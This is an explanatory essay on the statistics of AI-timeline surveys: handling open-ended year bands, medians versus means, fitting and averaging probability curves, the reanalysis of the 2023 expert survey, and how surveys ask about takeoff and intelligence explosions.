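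The spread of points on such a chart therefore measures how much people disagree with each other, not how unsure each person is. Drawing each range as a bar keeps that information. Giving narrow ranges more weight wouldn't be a good substitute, because people's ranges are usually too narrow for what they know.

### Bands with no upper end

Surveys that offer a list of periods usually end with something like "after 2060", which has no midpoint. Suppose 36 people give a date in 2026:

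| Band | Answers | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2035 | 8 | 8 |
| 2036 to 2045 | 12 | 20 |
| 2046 to 2060 | 8 | 28 |
| After 2060 | 8 | 36 |

To calculate a mean from midpoints, the analyst has to choose an end year for the last band. Ending it at 2100 puts those eight people at about 2080, and the mean of all 36 answers is 2050. Ending it at 2300 puts them at about 2180, and the mean is 2072. The same responses give a mean about 22 years later (100 × 8 / 36) because the midpoint assigned to eight of them is 100 years later.

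Economists have the same problem with incomes, since tables often end with a band such as "$200,000 or more". Von Hippel, Hunter and Drown describe the traditional solution in *Better estimates from binned income data* (2017). Analysts assume that the top incomes follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail, estimate the length of the tail from the counts in the last two bands, and use the tail's average in place of a midpoint. Because this average can be enormous or even infinite, von Hippel and his colleagues prefer the harmonic mean, a kind of average that very large values affect much less.

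For the waits in this example, the traditional method puts the last eight people at about 2238, which gives an overall mean of 2085. The harmonic mean puts them at about 2088, which lowers the overall mean to 2052. A more sophisticated method still relies on guesswork, because the survey did not record how far beyond 2060 those eight answers lie.

### Finding the median

The median avoids this problem as long as it falls in an earlier band. With 36 answers, it lies at the point where the running total reaches 18, which is in the 2036 to 2045 band. Eight answers come before that band, so the median is 10 answers into a band of 12. If the answers are spread evenly over the band's ten years, that is 10 × 10/12, or 8.3 years after the end of 2035, which falls in 2044. In general:

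median = start of band + width of band × (half of all answers − answers in earlier bands) / answers in the band

This is the same as plotting the running totals, joining them with straight lines and reading off the year at the halfway mark, as *Nonparametric Estimation of the Underlying Distribution of Binned Continuous Data* (2023) notes. The calculation doesn't use the last band's end year.

The median depends on how "never" answers are treated. In Emerj's singularity survey, the interpolated median is about 2072 if "likely never" counts as later than any date, and about 2055 if those answers are left out. These dates are rough because only five people chose the 2061 to 2100 band, so each of them accounts for eight years.

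Taking the midpoint of the median band is quicker than interpolating, but the result can be far from the actual median. AI Impacts lists the median of Klein's 2007 poll as "2030-2050", which has a midpoint of 2040. However, about half of the 888 answers were earlier than 2050, so the median must be close to 2050. AI Impacts uses 2050 when it compares the poll with public predictions.

The same comparison gives 2056 for the AI@50 poll, but the entry should be "after 2056" because the median falls in the open band "more than 50 years". By the shares in AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, the median is more than a quarter of the way through the respondents in that band if we leave out those who answered "never", and more than three-quarters of the way if we include them.

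An open band can also be harmless for one group and a serious problem for another. Armstrong's 2016 chart ended with a bar for waits of 75 years or more. That bar held only 8% of the AGI researchers' predictions, but half of those from people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, so that group's median sits at the bar's lower edge.

### What a compilation should publish

To redo the conversion, a reader needs each forecaster's original words, the date of the statement, both ends of any range, and the probability the range was meant to cover, if the forecaster gave one. The original words matter most, because applying a rule for ranges wouldn't reveal whether a forecaster was serious. For example, Dilmegani lists the MIT professor Patrick Winston's prediction as 2040. A commenter who followed the link pointed out that Winston seemed to be joking, since the full remark included "with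 a knife at my throat, I would say 20 years".

The compiler should also state the rules used to convert ranges and deadlines, such as "within thirty years", into single dates, and identify which entries required a judgment call. Ideally a second person converts the same statements without seeing the first person's dates, and the compiler reports how often the two disagree.

A report that groups answers into bands of years should give the exact boundaries of each band and the number of respondents in it. If the report gives a mean, it should also state the year the analyst chose as the end of the last band. If respondents originally typed exact years, the report should include the median of those years too. When von Hippel and colleagues estimated income inequality in 3,221 US counties, adding the known average income improved their results far more than switching between methods did. Similarly,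 an exact figure from the raw survey answers is likely to be more useful to readers than even a careful estimate of it from the bands.

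## Combining many answers into one result

Once every respondent has a single year, the analyst still has to combine the years into one date. Suppose five people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2500. The median is 2040, but the mean is 2133, even though four of the five expect the event by 2060. The mean depends mostly on how far away the latest date is.

Answers of "never" are harder to combine with the rest. To calculate a mean, the analyst has to drop them or invent a number for them. A median only requires ranking them after every date.

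| Fifth answer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2500 | 2133 | 2040 |
| 3000 | 2233 | 2040 |
| "Never", left out | 2041 | 2037.5 |
| "Never", entered as 100 million years | About 20 million years away | 2040 |
| "Never", counted as later than any date | None | 2040 |

Dropping the sceptic barely changes the median here, but leaving out such answers would matter if many people said "never". If three of the five did, the median would be "never", while an analyst who left them out would report a date based on only two people's answers.

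Yvain, the blogger who ran LessWrong's 2009 survey, reports in *Survey Results* that the mean year for the singularity was 9899 and the median was mid-2067. Yvain blames one person who answered 100,000, but among 166 respondents, one such answer raises the mean by only about 590 years, too little to explain the gap of nearly 8,000 years between the mean and the median. Either other people also gave very distant years, or the answer was really 1,000,000, which would fit if about 127 people answered the question.

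AI researchers' answers have the same problem. In the raw 2023 ESPAI data that Adamczewski tabulates, people who were asked in the fixed-probabilities format gave a median wait of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, but the mean was 1,310 years. For FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean about 784,000. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years, so three such answers among the roughly 390 people in that group would account for almost all of the FAOL mean.

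The median also has a weakness, since it doesn't show how spread out the answers are. The answers 2030, 2035, 2040, 2041 and 2042 have the same median as the five at the start of this section. A survey that reports a median should therefore also give the quartiles.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

To average the respondents' curves, Grace and colleagues need everyone's probability for the same years. But half of the respondents gave years instead of probabilities, and the others gave their last probability for 50 years ahead for FAOL but 40 years ahead for HLMI. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey that the team kept for consistency. So the team first draws a complete cumulative curve through or near each person's three points.

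The curve comes from the *gamma distribution*. If *t* is the number of years after the survey, its density is

f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

and the height of the cumulative curve at *t* is the area under this density from 0 to *t*. The term Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The other two symbols are the parameters that vary from person to person. The *scale*, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling it doubles every date. The *shape*, *k*, controls how lopsided the curve is. At *k* = 1 the event is most likely to come straight away, and at higher values the most likely date moves later and the density becomes more symmetrical. The mean wait is *k* × θ.

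The median answers in 2023 were a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. For a respondent who gave these answers, a gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fits very well, reaching those probabilities after about 5, 20 and 53 years.

Some respondents' answers fit badly, because a curve with two parameters can match any two points but usually not a third. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years (odds of 9 to 1), but the fitted curve implied a probability above 99.9% (about 7,000 to 1).

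Adamczewski traces such failures to the *loss function*, the rule that scores how far a curve is from the answers. Grace and colleagues add up the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. By this rule, missing one answer by 10 percentage points (a loss of 0.01) is slightly better than missing all three by 6 points (0.0108). The software may therefore choose a curve that matches two answers perfectly and misses the third, even when the curve then treats an event the respondent called probable as certain.

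Adamczewski prefers the *log loss*. For a stated probability *p* and a fitted probability *q*, it is −[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)], summed over the three points. This heavily penalises a curve for coming close to 0% or 100% when the respondent didn't. If we subtract the loss that even a perfect fit would have, the jump from a stated 90% to a fitted value above 99.9% is about ten times as bad as fitting 16%, 56% and 96% to answers of 10%, 50% and 90%.

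The choice of curve matters most for people whose 50% date lies far beyond the years in the question. In the fixed-years format, the median answers for FAOL were 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50. A gamma curve through those two points reaches 50% after 158 years, while a lognormal curve reaches it after 229. Nothing in the answers favours one curve over the other.

Yet Adamczewski found that neither the type of curve nor the loss function made much difference to the combined result. This example suggests why. The gamma and lognormal curves reach 50% at dates 71 years apart, but the team averages the curves' probabilities and never uses those dates. After 93 years, when the published FAOL forecast reaches 50%, the gamma curve is at 26% and the lognormal at 22%.

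### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

There are two ways to average a set of cumulative curves. Vertical averaging means picking a year and averaging everyone's probabilities for it. Horizontal averaging means picking a probability and averaging the years at which people's curves reach it.

Suppose one person spreads all their probability for the event evenly over 2030 to 2040, and another spreads theirs evenly over 2060 to 2160.

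| Year | First person | Second person | Averaging probabilities | Averaging years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 2040 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 2060 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 27% |
| 2100 | 100% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| 2160 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If we average the probabilities, the curve reaches 50% in 2040 and stays there until 2060, because neither person thinks the event could happen between those years. If we average the years, the 50% point is halfway between 2035 and 2110, at 2072.5. The curve then runs from 2045 to 2100, even though the first person was certain that the event would happen before 2045 and the second gave it a 60% chance of happening after 2100.

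Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, compare the two methods in general. (Quantiles here are the years at given probabilities.) Both methods give the same mean, 2072.5 in this example, but averaging quantiles always gives a narrower forecast. Its standard deviation here is about 16 years, compared with 43 for averaging probabilities, which includes the two people's disagreement in the uncertainty.

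If each forecaster's uncertainty is already about right, keeping their disagreement makes the combined forecast too wide. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared averaging probabilities with averaging quantiles, using professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. Averaging quantiles did better when the averaged probabilities were too cautious, as expected, but also when they were overconfident. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Busetti (2017) found that averaging quantiles also did better when individual forecasts had large biases.

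Other applications have favoured averaging probabilities. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call the overall results mixed and propose averaging at an angle between vertical and horizontal. They tested this on Covid deaths, economic surveys and electricity prices, where outcomes are soon known and an analyst can adjust the angle to fit the forecasters' record. Forecasts of human-level AI have no such record, so an analyst has to choose a method based on a view of why the forecasters disagree.

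If respondents broadly agree on what will happen but some date it too early and others too late, averaging the years lets their errors cancel. If they hold rival theories, one of which is right, averaging the probabilities makes more sense. Someone who trusts the two people in the example equally should think the event has an even chance of happening by 2040, and has no reason to expect it in 2050, which both rule out. Disagreements about AI look more like rival theories, especially between people who expect current methods to be enough and people who don't.

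Averaging years also fails in practice if even one respondent thinks the event may never happen. That person's probability curve levels off below 100%, so their year for any probability above that level is infinite, which makes the average infinite too. Adamczewski concludes that taking the median is the only workable way to combine ESPAI's years.

Some forecasters would instead combine the probabilities by taking the *geometric mean of odds*. For two people, this means multiplying their odds and taking the square root. If they give 1% and 10%, the result is 3.2%, compared with an ordinary mean of 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the geometric result falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean falls to 5.05%. Adamczewski finds this sensitivity attractive in theory, since 0.1% is a much stronger claim than 1%.

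*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary mean when we don't know which of two experts to trust. Giving each a 50% chance of being right yields 5.5%. The geometric mean also can't be used on ESPAI's unadjusted data, because many respondents answered 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the combined probability zero if nobody answered 100%.

Capping the extreme answers avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. Adamczewski found that if probabilities below 10% are counted as 10% and those above 90% as 90%, the geometric mean roughly matches the ordinary mean. He considers this cap extreme, since the survey asked for dates at 10% and 90%. But people's ranges on other subjects miss the truth so often that there is some reason to distrust near-certainty about AI too.

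### The median of the curves

Adamczewski's reanalysis replaces the mean of the probabilities with their median. The median curve is the same whether we take the median vertically (across probabilities at each date) or horizontally (across dates at each probability). If the middle respondent's curve is at 40% in 2050, half of the other curves reach 40% earlier and half reach it later, so 2050 is also the median date for 40%. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but hadn't found a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that it holds under certain conditions.

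If we add a third person who spreads their probability evenly over 2045 to 2055, the example shows how the median affects the result.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 2036 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Mean of years | 2053 | 2065 | 2077 |
| Median | 2047 | 2050 | 2053 |

The median curve is the same as the third person's curve. The group therefore appears confident that the event will happen within a few years of 2050, even though the three people disagree completely and only the third is confident of that.

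ESPAI's data show a milder version of this pattern. For HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations Adamczewski plots, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, so the median curve is steeper in every case. Opinions about FAOL in 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. When opinion splits like this, the median can climb quickly as believers come to outnumber sceptics, even if few individuals think FAOL is especially likely to arrive in those years.

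*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* finds that the median is better calibrated than the mean if the experts are independent and each is well calibrated. AI researchers probably meet neither condition, because they read the same papers and react to the same product launches, and their ranges are likely to be too narrow. Adamczewski makes no strong claim for the median and chose it mainly because it gives the same answer in both directions.

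### What the reanalysis changed

AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced Adamczewski's report in December 2024, along with open code that lets anyone vary the method. The report uses the same answers as Grace and colleagues but reaches a very different headline:

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
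| Earlier method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The table gives 2110 for FAOL, where Grace and colleagues published 2116.) The last row combines several changes. Adamczewski rates how much each one matters and how likely it is to be an improvement:

| Change | Impact | Confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Curves that pass through all three points, instead of gamma curves | Minimal | High |
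| Median of the curves instead of the mean | High | Very low |
| One result for HLMI and FAOL together | High | Moderate |
| Showing the range of individual curves | High, for readers' understanding | Very high |

The new curves match every answer exactly, so no loss function is needed to measure misfit. The drawback is that the fitting method is proprietary, although the fitted curves are public.

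The table of dates doesn't separate the effect of the median from the effect of pooling, but elsewhere in the report Adamczewski applies the new curves and the median to HLMI and FAOL separately. The 50% dates then stay very close to the published ones, so pooling accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073.

Using the median mainly changes the ends of the curve. With the earlier method, the 20% and 80% dates are 79 years apart for HLMI and 792 years apart for FAOL. In the new analysis, which pools the two groups, they are only 55 years apart. The pooled result therefore appears more certain than either group's alone, even though combining groups that disagree by about seven decades should make it less certain. The 80% date is also seven years earlier than it was for HLMI alone, although half of the pooled answers come from the more sceptical FAOL group.

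Adamczewski's fourth change partly makes up for this by shading the area between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the individual curves. By 2048, when the median is 20%, the middle half of respondents range from 1% to 60%. By 2103, when it is 80%, they range from 25% to 100%. This is the most useful of the four changes, and would be just as useful with the earlier method.

### Should HLMI and FAOL be pooled?

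Adamczewski's case for pooling starts with how similar the two events are. If the two questions are versions of one question, a survey should report one answer. Grace and colleagues already combine results from the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, which also give very different dates. Anyone who objects to pooling on principle should want those results published separately too.

The other argument is that readers will choose a headline date themselves if the survey doesn't provide one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL; six of those gave only HLMI, and one gave both. The sample is small, but readers of those seven articles would mostly have learned that researchers expect human-level AI by 2047, and not that the other group's forecast was much later.

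Pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers is harder to justify than pooling answers from the two formats. Both formats were used to ask about the same event under the same conditions, while HLMI and FAOL have different definitions and their questions came with different instructions and lead-ins. Pooling their answers gives a date for "all tasks or occupations", which isn't quite what either group was asked about.

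The pooled date also depends on how much weight each question gets, so it can change even if respondents' expectations don't. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL, so Adamczewski resamples the FAOL answers to make the two questions count equally. If every respondent counted equally, HLMI would have 69% of the weight and the date would be earlier. Adding a second question about occupations, with equal weight for each question, would probably make the date later.

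Averaging would still make sense if the two questions produced roughly equal and opposite errors, but there is no evidence that they do. Either date could be closer to what people would say on reflection, depending on what causes the gap. Pooling also hides changes like those between 2016 and 2022, when the two dates moved in opposite directions.

A simpler solution to the citation problem is to put both dates in one sentence, such as "2047 if the question is about tasks, 2116 if it is about occupations". This is only slightly longer than giving one date, and a journalist who wants to quote only one will at least have to notice the other.

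### Why a pooled median is not a consensus

*Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about the reanalysis, offers a bet to people whose timelines are much shorter than those of "the median AI expert". Adamczewski's suggested summary is that "the median expert thinks" automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. Such wording can suggest a typical researcher who holds this view, and that most colleagues hold similar ones.

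The researcher with the median answer for 2048 may not be the one with the median answer for 2103, so a single researcher who holds both views may not exist. Adamczewski also points out that nobody was asked about either year. The answers for 2048 varied widely, with a quarter of respondents putting the chance below 1% and another quarter putting it above 60%. The median could also have been 20% if everyone had answered between 15% and 25%, but "consensus" would be a fair description only in that case.

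Part of this spread comes from the two definitions and the two answer formats rather than from disagreement between people. A respondent who gave a low probability might have given a much higher one if they had received the other version. Adamczewski acknowledges the objection that expert opinion on the question may be unstable or undefined, but still thinks the results need a combined figure to be useful.

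The charts in Grace and colleagues' paper can give a false impression of agreement for a different reason. The narrow band around each averaged curve is a 95% confidence interval for the *mean*, which shows how much the curve might move if the team surveyed another sample of the same size. It narrows as more people respond, however much they disagree. The band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022, which the team attributes to the larger sample and not to any convergence of views. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

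## Asking how fast a takeoff will be

People's dates for human-level AI don't show how quickly they expect machines to move beyond it, however an analyst combines those dates. AI researchers seem to treat the two as separate matters. Between ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 rounds, the pooled date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but none of the median answers about what happens after HLMI changed, according to the figures Grace and colleagues give.

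Several takeoff questions concern an *intelligence explosion*, which I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s. In this scenario, AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn, and each round is faster than the last. Other questions specify no mechanism, only a starting point, such as HLMI, and a length of time.

### Subtracting one date from another

A survey that dates two stages of AI seems to give the speed of takeoff for free, since anyone can subtract one date from the other. Suppose three people answer like this:

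| | Human-level AI | AI far beyond humans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | 2060 | 30 years |
| Ben | 2040 | 2042 | 2 years |
| Carla | 2050 | 2053 | 3 years |
| Median | 2040 | 2053 | 3 years |

Two of the three people expect the takeoff to last three years or less, and the median of the three gaps is three years. The median dates are 13 years apart, which suggests a fairly slow takeoff that none of the three predicted. The 13-year figure is misleading because it comes from subtracting Ben's date for human-level AI from Carla's date for the later stage.

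Averages don't have this problem. The average dates are 2040 and about 2052, and the difference between them, just under 12 years, equals the average gap. But Ana's 30-year gap accounts for most of that average, so it is no better as a description of what the group expects.

The analyst can instead calculate each person's gap and then take the median, as the author of the Effective Altruism Forum polls did.

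Even that doesn't fully work if each date is a person's median year. The table could also describe three futures that one person considers equally likely. This person's median years would be 2040 and 2053, but they would give a two-thirds chance to a takeoff of three years or less. To find that out, researchers have to ask directly how long the takeoff will last.

Subtraction is least reliable when mostly different people date the two events, as in ESPAI. In the pooled 2023 forecasts, AI that can research and write a high-quality machine learning paper is 19 years away, and HLMI is 24 years away. The five-year gap is not reliable evidence that researchers expect AI to go from doing their job to doing everyone's in that time. The same subtraction gives the odd result that AI would solve the famous open problems in mathematics three years after HLMI.

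### Superintelligence within two years or thirty

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to give the probabilities that, within 2 years and within 30 years of that point, machines would be far better than even the best humans at most professions. Respondents chose each probability from a menu in steps of 1%.

The median answers were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years. On a straight line between these points, the chance reaches 50% about 19 years after HLMI. The four groups differed considerably:

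| Group | Responses | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | 50% chance, by straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 | 10% | 60% | 24 years |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 15% | 90% | 15 years |
| Greek association | 26 | 5% | 55% | 27 years |
| Most-cited authors | 29 | 5% | 50% | 30 years |

Müller and Bostrom summarise the result by saying that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. That fits the combined median, but the most-cited authors surveyed put the probability at no more than 50%. Participants in the AGI conferences probably pulled the combined figure up, since they supplied 42% of the responses and had chosen to attend meetings about building general AI.

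The averages were 19% and 62%, both closer to 50% than the medians were. Answers to the 30-year question had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, about the same spread as if half the respondents had answered 27% and the other half 97%, so the median of 75% describes the group poorly.

Asking respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist lets them answer even if they doubt it ever will. Seven of the 170 respondents ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and they could still say what would follow it. But they had to describe a world they didn't expect. An analyst also can't simply add the expected wait between HLMI and superintelligence to the group's HLMI date to get a date for superintelligence, because people who expect HLMI early may also expect a faster takeoff. In that case, each person's two answers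 should be kept together.

ESPAI asked about the same two periods but changed both the starting point and the endpoint. Its definition of HLMI is harder to meet, and its later stage is AI "vastly better" than humans at all professions. In 2023, the median answer for 2 years was again 10%, but this is not a replication because the questions differ.

ESPAI's result also rests heavily on the word "vastly". Machines that meet the definition of HLMI already outperform people in every profession, or nearly so, and the survey results don't reveal how much further respondents thought AI had to go. Someone who took "vastly" to mean twice as productive should give a much higher probability than someone who imagined a machine as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. (Grace and colleagues at one point describe the longer period as 20 years, but their table and charts all give 30.)

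### Three questions for one population

ESPAI has two other questions about what happens after AI reaches human level. One is about explosive improvement in the world's technology within 2 and 30 years of HLMI. The other presents the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in those systems will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents judged how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". According to AI Impacts, each participant in this part of the survey received only one of the three questions.

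| Question in the 2023 round | Answers | Median within 2 years | Median within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans | About 280 | 10% | 60% |
| Explosive technological progress | About 300 | 20% | 80% |
| The argument is broadly correct | 299 | "41–60%", with no separate periods | |

The software also assigned these questions at random, so a journalist reporting AI researchers' estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff could cite 10%, 20% or roughly an even chance, all from the same population.

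These answers may still be consistent. Explosive progress doesn't require any machine to be vastly better than a person. Millions of merely competent AI researchers, working day and night for little money, might be enough, so it makes sense that respondents gave explosive progress the higher probability. A bottleneck in laboratories or factories could keep technology advancing slowly even with vastly better machines, but the medians suggest that few respondents thought this more likely. They may also simply have thought "vastly better" was the stronger phrase.

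The argument specifies a five-year period, so its answers can be roughly compared with those to the question about explosive progress. If the probability of explosive progress rises in a straight line from 20% at 2 years to 80% at 30 years, it is 26% at 5 years. If it instead rises by the same amount each time the wait doubles, it is about 40%. The answers about the argument have an interpolated median of about 43%, near the bottom of the "41–60%" band. How closely the two questions agree therefore depends on how the probability grows between 2 and 30 years, which the survey didn't ask about.

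We should expect somewhat higher answers about the argument than about progress after HLMI anyway. The argument starts when AI systems *do* nearly all research, while HLMI requires only that they *could* do it, and companies and governments might take years to hand the work over. The argument is also only that progress "could" become ten times faster, so a respondent might give that a 20% chance and still call the argument broadly correct.

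Only one of the five medians changed between the first ESPAI in 2016 and the 2023 survey, when the probability of vastly better AI within 30 years rose from 50% to 60%. Grace and colleagues call the medians remarkably stable. This stability may partly reflect people's habit of answering in round numbers, since a median can stay at 20% while many individual answers shift around it. But it at least shows that the much earlier HLMI dates in 2023 didn't come with a general expectation of a faster takeoff.

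An intelligence explosion needs extra research effort to produce much faster progress, and ESPAI also has some evidence on whether it would. Respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been half as large. They thought that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have mattered least, and that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have mattered most. These answers count somewhat against a takeoff driven by AI researchers, who would supply effort and algorithms but not necessarily cheaper chips.

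However, the differences between inputs were modest. So many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question. Halving the number of researchers is also very different from multiplying it by a thousand.

### Do 53% of researchers think an intelligence explosion likely?

A headline in 2025 had 53% of machine learning researchers considering an intelligence explosion likely. The number comes from ESPAI's question about the argument, for which AI Impacts gives the full breakdown:

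| Answer | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% | 27 |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% | 60 |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% | 72 |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 72 |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% | 69 |

Only 29% chose "likely" or "quite likely". The 53% figure also includes the 24% who chose "about even chance". Counting that 24% as "unlikely" instead would be equally justified, and would produce the headline that 71% of researchers think an intelligence explosion unlikely.

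Some respondents in the middle band presumably leaned towards the argument. If half of them put its probability above 50%, the share of all respondents who thought it more likely than not would be 41%. That share could reach 53% only if everyone in the middle band did so. In short, 47% thought the argument unlikely to be broadly correct, 29% thought it likely and 24% were near the middle.

Grace and colleagues avoid the headline's mistake. Their chart's caption refers to a majority who chose one of three answers, including "about even chance". But the caption describes the event as progress becoming ten times faster within five years of HLMI, while respondents judged an argument that doesn't mention HLMI. Someone who copies the caption but leaves out "about even chance" would report a forecast that the survey didn't collect.

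### A threefold speed-up by a deadline

Respondents must largely decide for themselves what words such as "explosive" and "vastly" mean. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to replace such words with a number in a 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would become at least three times as fast.

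The pilot measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half the computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The event was a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grew by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

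Fitting six years of growth in effective compute into two requires cubing the annual growth factor. If that factor was *g*, six years of growth multiplied effective compute by *g*⁶, and matching this in two years requires a factor of *g*³ per year. Tenfold annual growth, for example, would have to become thousandfold annual growth.

The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI systems did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. Assuming a very good score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, made little difference, since many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027.

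These conditional forecasts help to show why people disagree. The gap between the two groups seems to come more from different expectations about whether AI will manage long research projects than from different views about what would follow. But the groups still disagreed about what would happen if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the pilot's experts thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more doubtful.

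Assuming such an impressive result barely changed the experts' median, which went from 20% to 20.5%. In one person's answers, so small a change would mean either that they were already nearly sure of the result or that it hardly mattered to them. The same reasoning doesn't necessarily apply to the medians of eight people, which one changed answer could shift noticeably. METR itself treats the results as suggestive.

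The 2029 deadline is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in takeoff. A steady threefold speed-up would have to begin by January 2027 to last two years by the deadline. Someone who expected AI progress to become a hundred times faster in 2032 should therefore have answered close to 0%, the same as someone who expected no speed-up at all. The pilot measured only whether respondents expected a speed-up soon, so a low number is compatible with belief in a very fast takeoff later.

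Participants also interpreted the event differently, despite its precise definition. METR found from their written reasons that experts generally took a threefold speed-up to imply AGI, while superforecasters were split. This may help explain their very different views about its consequences. For each of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The two groups still differed when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold speed-up.

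### Asking about signs of acceleration

LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, took a less direct route. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the team designed the questions around the idea that AI could improve AI development so much that its capabilities explode. But the published highlights contain no probability of an explosion and no estimate of its speed. Panelists instead forecast things that people can count:

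| Measure | Recent level | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Score on hard problems in a programming test | Not given | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Share of beginners among new hires at 15 large technology companies | 7% | About the same through 2040 |
| Value per employee at top AI companies | $14.2 million | $20 million by the end of 2030 |
| Capacity of the largest type of data centre | 36 gigawatts in 2024 | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |

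It will eventually be possible to check all of these forecasts, which may never be possible for forecasts of an intelligence explosion. The programming forecast was soon proved wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems shortly after the survey closed, reaching the median expert's forecast for 2030 about five years early.

Inferring a belief about takeoff from these answers is much harder. The data-centre forecast implies growth of about 17% a year, which does not sound explosive. But participants in METR's pilot thought that improvements to models after their initial training were the part of AI progress most likely to speed up, and that the supply of physical computing power was unlikely to. A panelist who agreed with them could forecast both ordinary growth in data centres and a fast takeoff. Value per employee is just as ambiguous, because some panelists explained high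 valuations as a bubble. These indicators would be more useful alongside a direct question about takeoff, because analysts could then see which forecasts differ between people who expect an explosion and people who don't. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to asking a direct question in LEAP's eighth wave, which asked when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would occur.

### What researchers mean by an explosion

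Interviews can clarify what a questionnaire leaves unclear. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way, and all but two were comfortable discussing such an event as the natural result of automating AI research. One scientist at a leading AI company defended the term "singularity", saying "I view it as an event horizon."

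Participants who shared a vocabulary still made different forecasts. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes an excellent programmer, then handles parts of research projects and finally runs whole projects alone. Beyond that point, they differed widely on when an explosion would happen and how fast it would be. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. If a survey asked these 25 people "Do you expect an intelligence explosion?", many could give the same answer while disagreeing about the speed.

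The definition that participants received contained no number of years, so it wouldn't have settled the question of speed. It described AI developing better AI "faster and better than the last time", with exponential growth in capabilities and, eventually, no need for humans. Exponential growth isn't much of a threshold, because growth of 10% a year is exponential, and so is doubling every week. A later essay on the interviews, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), defines recursive self-improvement as AI designing a more powerful version of itself, which can then design a more powerful one. That process could run quickly or slowly.

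The interviews are good evidence of how researchers talk, but not of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. Seven of them came from searches for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", and another ten came through personal contacts and other participants' recommendations. People who find the subject silly had few ways to be invited and little reason to accept.

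### Defined milestones instead of a singularity

The AI Futures Project avoids asking for the date of an explosion by dating two stages that an explosion would pass through. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, posted on 10 November, define them like this:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
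- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so can automate all white-collar work.

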